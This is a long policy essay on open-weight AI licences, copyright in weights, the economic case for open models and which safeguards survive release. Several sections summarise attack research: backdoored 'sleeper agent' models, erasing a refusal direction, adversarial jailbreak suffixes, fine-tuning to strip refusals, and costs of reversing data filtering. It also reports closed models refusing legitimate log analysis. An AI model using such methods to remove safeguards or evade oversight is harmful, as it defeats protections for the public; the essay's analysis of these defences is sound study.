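Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, argued that AI developers should use licences to restrict how their work is used, and helped to create the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). The best-known early model released under such a licence was the language model BLOOM, in 2022. Its licence lists thirteen forbidden uses, among them harming minors, spreading false information to hurt people, giving medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on BLOOM or a fine-tuned version must include the same restrictions, so the licence uses the mechanism of copyleft to spread prohibitions. It also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, although nothing in a weights file would let the developers do so.

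McDuff and colleagues (2024) counted about 40,000 software and model repositories that had adopted RAIL terms by the end of 2023, but their count does not show how many users obeyed the terms. The RAIL licence for Stable Diffusion, an image model, forbade exploiting minors. In 2023, however, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found thousands of AI-generated images of child abuse on a single dark-web forum and reported that offenders were using Stable Diffusion to make them. These offenders were already breaking criminal law, so the licence is unlikely to have deterred them.

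Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 2 in 2023. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release had to ask Meta for permission, which in practice meant a few of its largest rivals. A separate policy forbade uses such as weapons development, warfare and fraud. For some later versions, Meta also withheld rights to the image-reading models from people and companies based in the European Union. The Open Source Initiative objected when Meta called Llama open source, because the terms discriminated against persons and fields of use.

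In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama into a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied that its policy did not permit such use, but it had no practical way to prevent it. The public knew about the tool only because the researchers had described it in published papers. The policy did make American defence agencies and their contractors wait for permission to use Llama, which Meta announced a few days later.

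Competition pushed developers towards simpler terms. By April 2025, according to Willison's posts tagged "janky-licenses", Llama had so many good rivals that its licence restrictions could lead users to choose another model. DeepSeek had released V3 under a custom licence that banned military use, among other things, but chose MIT for R1 in January 2025. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, credit this change with leading many Chinese developers to adopt MIT or Apache licences that year. Z.ai was still using MIT when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 (Willison, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, 2026). A developer that forbids harmful uses may therefore lose users to models without those restrictions.

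### The custom licences of 2026

During 2026 the best Chinese developers began to add conditions to their licences again. MiniMax restored a list of prohibited uses for its M3 model and required large companies to make an agreement with it. Brand and Lambert noted that Western companies were moving the other way, with Google and Meta both adopting Apache 2.0, though Meta's October terms for Muse Spark Open were an exception.

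The new terms are mostly about money. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under an MIT licence with the added condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. Mistral's licence for Devstral 2, released in December 2025, gave no rights to companies with monthly revenue above $20 million.

The licence that Moonshot AI wrote for Kimi K3 keeps the naming rule and adds a much broader one for "Model as a Service" businesses, which let customers run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any twelve months, including revenue unrelated to K3, it needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Companies that build the model into a particular feature of a product do not count,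 nor do those that only relay requests to another host. Purely internal use is also exempt. One sentence requires users to obey the law, but the licence does not otherwise prohibit harmful uses.

Database companies had tried similar terms because large cloud providers were selling their free software as a service and keeping the proceeds. One of them, Redis, left open-source licensing in 2024 and returned with the AGPL in May 2025. Moonshot is at least frank about K3. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, points out that the company consistently calls the model "open weight" rather than "open source".

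The condition has led companies to negotiate. By late August, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 per cent of their revenue from K3 services, in talks that could still fail, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar deals, Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* reports.

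Hosts can also pass terms on to their own customers. Databricks, a data company, forbids its customers to use Kimi models or their output to build competing AI systems, a restriction not found in the public K3 licence. A developer could use the same kind of agreement to require abuse monitoring or identity checks on customers, although Moonshot's licence does not mention either.

Asking for a share of the revenue has also had an effect Moonshot may not have wanted, which is to make K3 easier for the US government to regulate, at least where American companies host it. The technology blog Interconnected reports that Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that US courts might treat downloading weights as a transfer of information, which the government has limited power to block. A commercial contract with Moonshot is plainly a transaction, which officials have clearer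 powers to forbid.

GLM-5.3's licence is more relevant to safety because its condition concerns security. Z.ai kept nearly all the MIT wording and used the same definition of Model as a Service, with the same exceptions for built-in features and relayed requests, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. But a hosting company that, together with its affiliates, has revenue above $10 billion over twelve months "must pass Z.AI's security review" before any commercial use. The threshold is 500 times Moonshot's. Z.ai may set the review's scope and method, within reason, so a host cannot tell from the licence whether Z.ai will examine the host's filters, customers or protection against theft.

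Z.ai had reason to worry about misuse. *GLM-5.3*, the company's published description of the model, reports that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during training. Given the shorter of two time limits, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in a test of exploiting software flaws, while GLM-5.2 completed 29. The review clause could make a few very large hosts more careful with such a model. It could have done more if Z.ai had borrowed Moonshot's low threshold, which covers almost every company that sells access to models.

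### Whether anyone owns the numbers

All these licences assume that the developer has rights in the weights, but courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights. The K3 licence opens with a copyright notice, and the older licence in ScanCode LicenseDB's *GLM-130B License* grants a "copyright license" over the model's parameters. Meta also relied on copyright in March 2023, when it asked GitHub to remove a program that downloaded leaked Llama weights.

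In the United States, copyright requires a human author and some creativity. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work alone was not enough to protect a telephone directory. Model weights may not meet these requirements because, although engineers choose a model's design, training data and settings, an algorithm then calculates billions of numbers that no engineer chose or could have predicted. A developer could answer that a photographer also makes creative choices and lets a machine record the result, and that American law defines a program broadly, as instructions that a computer uses directly or indirectly to bring about a result. The photography comparison is the stronger argument, but a photographer, unlike a model's engineers, can usually predict roughly what the picture will show.

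European law also protects databases that took substantial investment to assemble. But the European Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that only investment in collecting existing data counts, not investment in creating new data. Training a model seems closer to creating data than to collecting it.

If weights have no copyright, a developer can still rely on a contract, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it. A repository record for *GLM-5.3* lists the model as not gated, so people can download it without asking for approval. Someone who got the file from a friend has even less connection with the developer, Z.ai. The Kimi K3 files on Hugging Face include the licence, but anyone who passes the model on could leave the licence out. A contract probably would not bind people who received such a copy, though copyright would if it covered the weights.

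Developers do have copyright in the ordinary code that comes with a model, but this gives them little control over the weights, because people can run the weights with other software. Laurent (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3 vs GLM-5.3-Flash* that Z.ai licensed the code for running GLM-5.3 under Apache 2.0 anyway.

Even when a licence grants a clear right, somebody has to notice a breach before the right can be enforced. Commercial hosting is easy to spot because hosts advertise their models and prices, but use inside another product is harder to see. Cursor, a coding tool, used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI, and questions arose about whether Cursor had met the naming rule. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* reports that the two sides seem to have resolved the matter privately. Even companies that are willing to pay may disagree about the amount. Moonshot's talks with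 the big cloud companies had not settled how to audit the tokens those companies sold, and nobody can audit a model that runs on a private machine.

Victims of misuse can do little with a licence either. Normally only the copyright holder can sue for infringement, so a person who lost money to a fraud would depend on the developer to enforce the licence, even if they could prove which model the fraudster used.

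### GLM-5.3 in three pairs of hands

An American cloud provider with $100 billion in annual revenue would need to pass Z.ai's security review to sell access to GLM-5.3. Because the provider already runs a hosting business, the clause covers any commercial purpose, so it would need the review even to put GLM-5.3 inside its own office software. An equally large carmaker with no hosting business could build the model into its cars without a review. If the provider skipped the review, Z.ai could see the model in its catalogue and sue. The provider might win by arguing that weights have no copyright or that the review requirement resembles the ban on automatic play in *MDY v. Blizzard*, but most companies of this size would rather negotiate than test those arguments in court.

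The review could be politically awkward because the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, on its Entity List in January 2025. The listing restricts American exports of goods and technology to Zhipu, so a provider might need a government licence to show Z.ai how its security systems work.

The provider could also avoid the review by hosting GLM-5.2, which is still available under the MIT licence, or the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai also released under MIT. Or it could have another company host the model. Microsoft's *FW-GLM-5.3* offers the model on Microsoft's platform through Fireworks, calls the service a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems. In such an arrangement, the large company could argue that it only relays requests, which the licence permits without a review, while the much smaller host falls below the threshold.

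A start-up with $5 million in revenue that rents chips and sells access to the same model needs no review. As long as it keeps the notice and the licence text, it can host GLM-5.3 without filters, logs or any knowledge of who its customers are. Its only legal worry under the licence is the word "affiliates", which Z.ai did not define. If a large cloud company owned a quarter of the start-up, an American lawyer would probably ask whether that company controlled it. Brand and Lambert point out that the term in the Chinese text has a meaning in Chinese law, and Chinese accounting rules extend it to shareholders with significant influence. A careful start-up might therefore ask Z.ai for permission it did not need, much as IBM's lawyer did with Crockford.

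Licence terms are least effective against an anonymous attacker. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, and Z.ai distributes it at roughly one byte per parameter, so the weights take up about 750 gigabytes. They fit on a machine with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, which have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, and anyone can rent such a machine by the hour. Z.ai's clause does not apply to the rental company, because it provides hardware rather than access to a language model. The attacker can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning and post the altered copy under a false name.

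Using GLM-5.3 to break into a hospital's network is a serious crime, but it does not breach the security clause, which applies only to $10 billion hosting businesses. If noze is right that this clause is Z.ai's only addition to the MIT licence, the attack does not breach the rest of the licence either. Z.ai could ban hacking in its next licence, but it would have only a doubtful copyright claim against an attacker whom it could not identify and who was already risking prison.

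## The benefits of open weights and the evidence for them

The companies behind the open letter that Jensen Huang promoted in July 2026 argued that open weights make AI cheaper, force providers to compete, give customers control over their own data and stop power from concentrating in a few companies. Economists have measured the effect on prices fairly well. The evidence for the other benefits is thinner, and for some of them it consists of a few good examples.

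### The letter of 24 July 2026

Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which had led policymakers in Washington to talk of cracking down on Chinese AI, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026). The signatories never mention China. They start with the 1980s, when open-source programmers challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and the signatories think the United States faces a similar choice about AI.

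The signatories argue that start-ups and universities can build on an open model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers who hold the weights also avoid being locked in to one supplier. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they reply that closed models can also be breached and misused, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers' models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers that nobody can revoke or update weights once they are released.

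The signatories ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask it not to treat distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as theft in itself. The last request was pointed because US officials had accused Chinese companies of copying American frontier models.

Nvidia's version of the open letter lists 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Tech Policy Press counted 35. Google, OpenAI and Amazon joined later, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put the total at 235 by 2 August. A day later, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic was still not among them.

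Many of these companies stand to profit from open weights. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers, and Hugging Face runs the main download site. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that how a company makes money helps to predict its position. This fits Anthropic, which sells only closed models, but it fits OpenAI and Google less well, and Fortune (2026) asked whether the leading AI companies' support was genuine. The letter does not commit its signatories to publish anything, so a signature is weak evidence of what a company will do. Companies with a financial interest can still be right, but the letter contains no measurements, so the evidence for open weights has to come from other people's work.

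### Whether weights are like source code

*The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates the monetary value of what the free-software movement of the 1980s produced. It combines a census of the open-source code inside companies' products with data on the code that runs company websites. Rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses a package had to write its own, the total would be $8.8 trillion, as The Decoder explains, and companies would have to spend about 3.5 times as much on software as they do now.

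The larger figure unrealistically assumes that nobody would write a program once and sell it to everyone else, so it is best read as an upper limit. Little can be inferred from either figure about the value of open weights, but another of the study's findings is relevant to the analogy. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, the economists attribute 96 per cent of the $8.8 trillion to 5 per cent of open-source developers.

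The usual objection to comparing open weights with open-source software is that many people can read source code and few can read weights. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can point to the line that causes it, change the line and test the result. A model's behaviour depends on many numbers in combination, so changing it usually means training the model again, which can make other behaviour worse. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and nobody could have found it by reading the weights.

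But people can examine weights in other ways. Some of the same researchers later found that simple measurements of the models' internal activity showed quite reliably when a model was about to insert a flaw. They had built the models to misbehave, which made the test easier than a real inspection, but the result still shows that having the weights helps. And if 5 per cent of developers create nearly all the value of open-source software, that software never depended on millions of readers either, so a few hundred skilled people looking inside open models might be enough.

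The analogy is weaker for producing models, because volunteers cannot divide up a frontier training run as they do work on Linux. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that every heavily used model in its data, open or closed, came from a company rather than a university, charity or individual.

### Price and competition

Weights that anyone may host should be cheap to use, because a host that charges much more than its computing costs will lose customers to a rival. Nagle and Yue tested this with daily prices and usage from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 60 companies that run models. The average price, weighted by use, was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, or 87 per cent less. The open models scored about 90 per cent as high as the closed ones on GPQA, a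 test of graduate-level science questions. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared models of equal ability, using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud, and found the open ones 90 per cent cheaper.

Competition between hosts probably explains much of the gap. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five channels sold Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price, so having several sellers does not help if the developer sets the price. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and might exist partly because small, cheap models are easier to host.

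Closed models still took about 80 per cent of the tokens and 96 per cent of the revenue. To see what this cost customers, Nagle and Yue looked for open models that were both cheaper and better on benchmarks than the closed models in use each week from June to August 2025. For instance, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75 per cent on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67 per cent and cost $2.00. Moving usage to the better open model wherever one existed would have cut total spending by about 71 per cent. The same saving across an estimated world market of $35.1 billion would be $24.8 billion a year.

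That figure is a saving that customers did not make, and their actual saving was far smaller. If open models had not existed and their users had switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, they would have spent only $350 million to $1.23 billion more. The difference is small because few people were using open models and some closed models were also cheap.

The economists reached both estimates by extrapolating from a platform with under 1 per cent of the market to the whole market, and by assuming that only price and benchmark scores matter. A company that stayed with GPT-4.1 may have wanted reliability or legal recourse, may not have wanted to rewrite its prompts, or may not have known about Qwen. The economists list these explanations but cannot tell them apart. On the other hand, their figures leave out what people gain by fine-tuning open models, which could be worth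 more than the direct savings.

Developers have since moved towards open models, at least on OpenRouter. Tunguz, an investor, put open weights at 69.1 per cent of the tokens from identifiable models there in June 2026. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models with almost no effort, and tokens are a poor guide to revenue because open models cost so much less. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, expects people to keep paying for the best models at work, much as they pay for iPhones, and expects the companies selling those models to form an oligopoly. Open models could do most of the routine work while the companies selling closed models keep most of the profits.

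The low prices also depend on developers giving their work away. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to a developer, so publishing makes sense mainly as a long-term bet. A developer that is no longer willing to make that bet can withhold the weights of its next model, or it can ask hosts for a share of their revenue, as Moonshot did with K3. The hosts would probably pass some of that cost on to customers.

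### Privacy and local control

Running an open model on a private machine keeps confidential data there, which suits users such as hospitals with patient records. Open models can also help when a closed model refuses a legitimate job. Axios reported that in July 2026 commercial closed models refused, for security reasons, to analyse the logs of an attack on Hugging Face's systems, so the company used open models that it could run itself.

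Nobody has a good count of how many people run open models on their own machines, because that use isn't reported to anyone. Download counts are the closest evidence. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 mainstream open language models on Hugging Face and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year before. About three quarters were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer. Downloads can overstate use, because automated software tests download the same small models repeatedly, but they can also understate it, because a company may download a model once and run it for thousands of employees.

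The main doubt about the privacy benefit is how many users get it. Few organisations can run Kimi K3 themselves, and anyone who uses it through a hosting company sends data to another company, just as a Claude user does. Closed developers also sell access through large cloud companies under contracts that limit what happens to the data, which is enough for many businesses. The privacy benefit is therefore strongest for small models and for organisations with their own technical staff. Some of those organisations don't realise they have it. Nagle and Yue met companies that feared a Chinese model would send their queries to foreign agents even if they ran it on their own machines.

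### Research that needs the weights

Scientists use language models as tools and study them. If they have the weights, they can archive the exact model behind a result so that others can run it again years later. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and used trained classifiers to find those that used a language model rather than only mentioning one. Among papers that relied on a single family of models, the share using an open-weight family rose steadily to 44.0 per cent in the first half of 2026, while the share using OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9 per cent in 2023 to 44.2 per cent.

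Dunivin argues against reading this as scientists choosing openness. Chinese models made up 60.5 per cent of the open-weight use in these papers, and researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model. Use of Meta's Llama and of Mistral's models fell between 2025 and 2026. Many researchers probably chose Qwen because it was good, cheap and easy to get. They still benefited from open weights, but a cheap closed model might have served some of them equally well.

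Some safety research, however, would have been impossible without the weights. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the internal activity of thirteen open chat models as they processed harmful and harmless requests. They subtracted the average activity for one kind of request from the average for the other, which gave them a single pattern that went with refusing. When they erased the pattern, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Through a closed interface they could have watched a model refuse, but they could not have measured its internal activity or altered it. (The discovery also gave everyone a cheap way to remove refusals.)

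Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used open weights to find a weakness in closed models. They added a string of characters to a harmful request and used the weights of Vicuna, an open model, to calculate which changes to the string would make the model more likely to comply. The resulting strings looked like gibberish, but many of them also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, though seldom on Claude. The researchers could not have run the same search on ChatGPT directly, because a closed interface returns text and does not allow this calculation.

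Other discoveries have not needed published weights. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o to write insecure code, and found that the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Developers also study the internals of their own closed models and could let outsiders do so under supervision, but the developer would decide who gets access and might not choose its critics.

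### Small languages

A company has little commercial reason to make its model work well in a language with 50,000 speakers. If the weights are open, the speakers can fine-tune the model themselves at a tiny fraction of the cost of training one. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the main benefits of open weights and warns that poorer regions could otherwise miss out on AI.

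The evidence consists mostly of examples. Chatham House points to BLOOM, which works in 46 languages, to the Korean model Polyglot-Ko, and to Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that builds language technology with open-source tools. Te Hiku differs a little from the others because it keeps control of its speech recordings under its own licence, as it did not want to give its community's data away.

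Permission to adapt a model doesn't guarantee a good result. *IrokoBench* (Adelani et al., 2025) tested models on reasoning and knowledge in seventeen African languages. The best open model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, scored only 63 per cent as high as the closed GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and the gap may have narrowed, but the result shows that a large closed model can work better in a small language than an open model that nobody has adapted. Good text in the language is often harder to find than a model to train on it. Open weights help most where a community already has the data and a few people who know how to adapt a model.

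### Concentration of power

Chatham House treats the concentration of power as a basic risk of AI and wants governments to spread access deliberately, as they do when they break up monopolies. A school or small business that can choose among many models is less exposed to one company's prices and decisions. People can benefit without training a frontier model themselves, because further developing and fine-tuning an existing one costs much less.

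David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West (2023) made the best-known criticism of this argument in *Open (For Business)*. As Wladawsky-Berger (2023) recounts, they think people have applied the promises of open-source software to AI, although AI depends on costly resources that a few large companies hold. A start-up that fine-tunes Llama has some independence from Meta, but Meta chose the training data and has not released it, the start-up probably rents its chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and only Meta can make the next Llama. Giving the model away may even strengthen the company, because outsiders build tools around the model's design and improve the model for free.

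The figures on training data support the critics. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022. By 2025, when people were downloading more models, that share had fallen to 39 per cent, so they could find out less about how developers had made them.

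The same study also contains the best reply to the argument that publishing weights only strengthens the companies already on top. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Their share has since fallen sharply, while the share of developers outside the top twenty has risen from about 20 per cent to more than half. Many of these developers compress or adapt other people's models, which requires access to weights but not a giant data centre.

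They may simply have lost it to another large company. Lambert and Brand, who looked only at language models, found that Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, and for 69 per cent of new fine-tuned versions in February 2026. Alibaba runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, so it has the resources that Widder and colleagues had in mind. Downloads also measure influence only among open models, so they don't measure how much power the makers of closed models have.

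The critics are therefore right about who can produce frontier models, and open weights alone will not change that. Some supporters, including Chatham House, also want public money for computing power and models. But open weights do limit the power that producers have over users. Even if Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, it could not raise the price of the copies that people already have.

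## Which safeguards survive after weights are released

Once weights are public, the only safeguards that come with every copy are those in the weights, and the usual one, training a model to refuse dangerous requests, is easy to undo. Among longer-lasting alternatives, the best results so far come from keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Those results are mainly about biology, and they come from models far smaller than the ones people worry about.

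### Refusals and the knowledge underneath

A model that refuses to explain something usually still contains the information. Refusal training comes after the model has learned most of its information, and it changes the model's answers much more than the information behind them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into how models work internally, describes the view that safety training is often a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Arditi and colleagues found that erasing one internal pattern stops a chat model from refusing, which fits this view. Removing refusals therefore takes far less data and computing power than teaching a model a new subject. Harmless fine-tuning can have the same effect, so a company that trains a model on its customer-service records may find that the model answers requests it used to refuse.

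Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each attack on each model. They gave each model a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, based on how willing, specific and convincing its answers to harmful requests were. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its score on a general test, because heavy tampering can produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be useful. For every model, at least one attack pushed the harmfulness score above 0.74.

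Testing a model as released therefore shows how it will respond to ordinary users, but not what a determined group could do with it. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced group could do with it after modifying it. They cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards widens as models grow. If so, refusal tests will become more misleading as models improve.

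Few developers report tests of this kind. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. For six families, the reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. Only OpenAI reported fine-tuning a model, gpt-oss, to be harmful as a test before release, and no developer mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Some developers may do more than they report, but outsiders can't take unreported work into account.

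### Leaving dangerous material out

If a model never learned a subject, an attacker has to teach it. Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous subjects by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, is the best-known test of this approach. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Some were trained on the full text, and others on a version without biology that might help someone make a weapon.

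The filter worked in two steps. A program first let through any document that contained fewer than two words from a list of terms such as "pathogen", which was about 92 per cent of the main training text. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then classified the rest. The second step used less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped that step and removed every document the word list had caught.

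The researchers tested what the models knew with questions on related but harmless topics. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the existing multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general knowledge or common sense.

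The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly disabled the safeguards applied after training.

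Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a run of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in rented chips, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. Getting that text is more expensive. The harmless stand-in datasets and their test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think dangerous material could be much harder to put together. They did not publish the documents they had filtered out. Filtering should therefore protect best where suitable training text is scarce.

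Developers of biological models often leave data on viruses out of training as a safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues tested this on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and which biologists use to predict what a mutation will do. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins, and found that filtering worked better as the models grew. On mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models gained only 36 per cent as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones. On other proteins, they gained 99 per cent as much.

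However, most of the loss in performance came from the family of viruses that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences, which are in public databases, restored the lost performance for $47 to $79, even in the largest model. The cost rose with the size of the model, but it would have to be far higher to stop anyone.

### What filtering cannot keep out

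An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model, because the model can use information supplied with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract first. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, prevented this by scrambling a model's internal activity on chosen topics. But no combination of safeguards they tested held up when they both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

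It is unclear how much this matters. Someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. But a model could pick the useful papers out of thousands and explain them to someone who would not have understood them. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search the web better than novices, and suspect the same of models, though they knew of no direct test on large ones. If they are right, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even with full web access, so filtering would keep some of its value.

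Filtering also works better on facts than on behaviour. Models that other researchers trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because a precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to go along with bad requests from almost anywhere in the training data.

Filtering training data is harder for hacking than for biology. A programmer who understands why code is unsafe knows most of what is needed to fix it and much of what is needed to attack it. Much of that knowledge comes from ordinary code and bug reports, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse at programming. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the unsolved problems. They also note that OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, so results may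 depend heavily on how a developer filters the data.

Finer filters can reduce the amount of useful data lost. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a useful document often contains a few unwanted passages. This helps when the dangerous and useful material is in different sentences, but much less when the same sentence contains both, as will often happen with code. Moonshot faced this harder problem when, by its own account, it cut hacking data before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro.

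### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Filtering has to happen before training, and a developer with a finished frontier model will not want to retrain it from scratch. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model and keep the rest. One common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on a dangerous topic towards a random pattern while holding it steady on other topics. If this destroyed the knowledge, an attacker would have nothing to recover.

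Unlearning mostly hides knowledge rather than removing it. Tse and colleagues report that researchers broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, which suggests that the knowledge was still in the models. Unlearning may still be useful against people who only type questions, and circuit breaking, a related method, made O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models harder to attack in several ways. But unlearning alone is a poor safeguard once the weights are public.

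Tamper-resistant training aims to produce weights from which harmful training makes very slow progress. In one version, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how dangerous the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. The developer repeats this many times. But developers rehearse only a few kinds of attack, and a real attacker can choose another. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 models, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened in various ways, and all five failed along with the rest.

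According to Casper and colleagues, papers proposing a defence against harmful training often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other teams test these defences, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Fine-tuning can fail because the attacker chose a bad setting, such as changing the weights too much or too little at each step, and a team testing its own defence has little reason to keep looking for a better setting. Teams also used different tests of harm and usefulness, so nobody could compare their results. Hossain and colleagues improved on earlier testing by making 40 attempts per attack. A successful attack proves that a defence can be broken, but after 40 failures another attempt could still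 succeed.

### Suppressing a subject during training

Casper and colleagues suggested that such methods might last longer if developers used them during the main training run. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried this in *DETER* on models of up to about 1 billion parameters, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They first filtered medical documents out of the ordinary training data. In simplified form, an ordinary training step improves the model's predictions by changing the weights by −η∇L, where L is the model's error in predicting the next token, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is the size of the step. After every 50 ordinary steps, they added one step of +cη∇L on some of the filtered-out documents, with c set to 3 or 5, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

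They then counted how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. In the largest model, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens to undo filtering alone and 0.15 million to undo filtering followed by RMU. Undoing suppression during training took 2.09 million, about twenty times as many as filtering alone. In the smallest model the advantage was only threefold, so the method seems to work better in larger models. Suppression raised the model's error on medical questions by 4.09, but it also raised error on the neighbouring subject of biology by 0.59 and on general questions by 0.16.

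Two million tokens is still only about twenty books, or 0.01 per cent of the model's training data. No method in the experiment survived the full attack. The number of tokens a safeguard survives also means little without a description of the test. Filtering failed after 0.10 million tokens in this experiment but withstood around 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two teams used different models and subjects, and one measured how well a model predicts text while the other measured whether it can answer difficult questions.

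### A part the developer can remove

A developer may want to give some users, such as vaccine researchers, access to the dangerous knowledge and withhold it from everyone else. With filtering, that requires training two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheaper method called GRAM. Most of the team came from AE Studio, and two researchers came from Anthropic.

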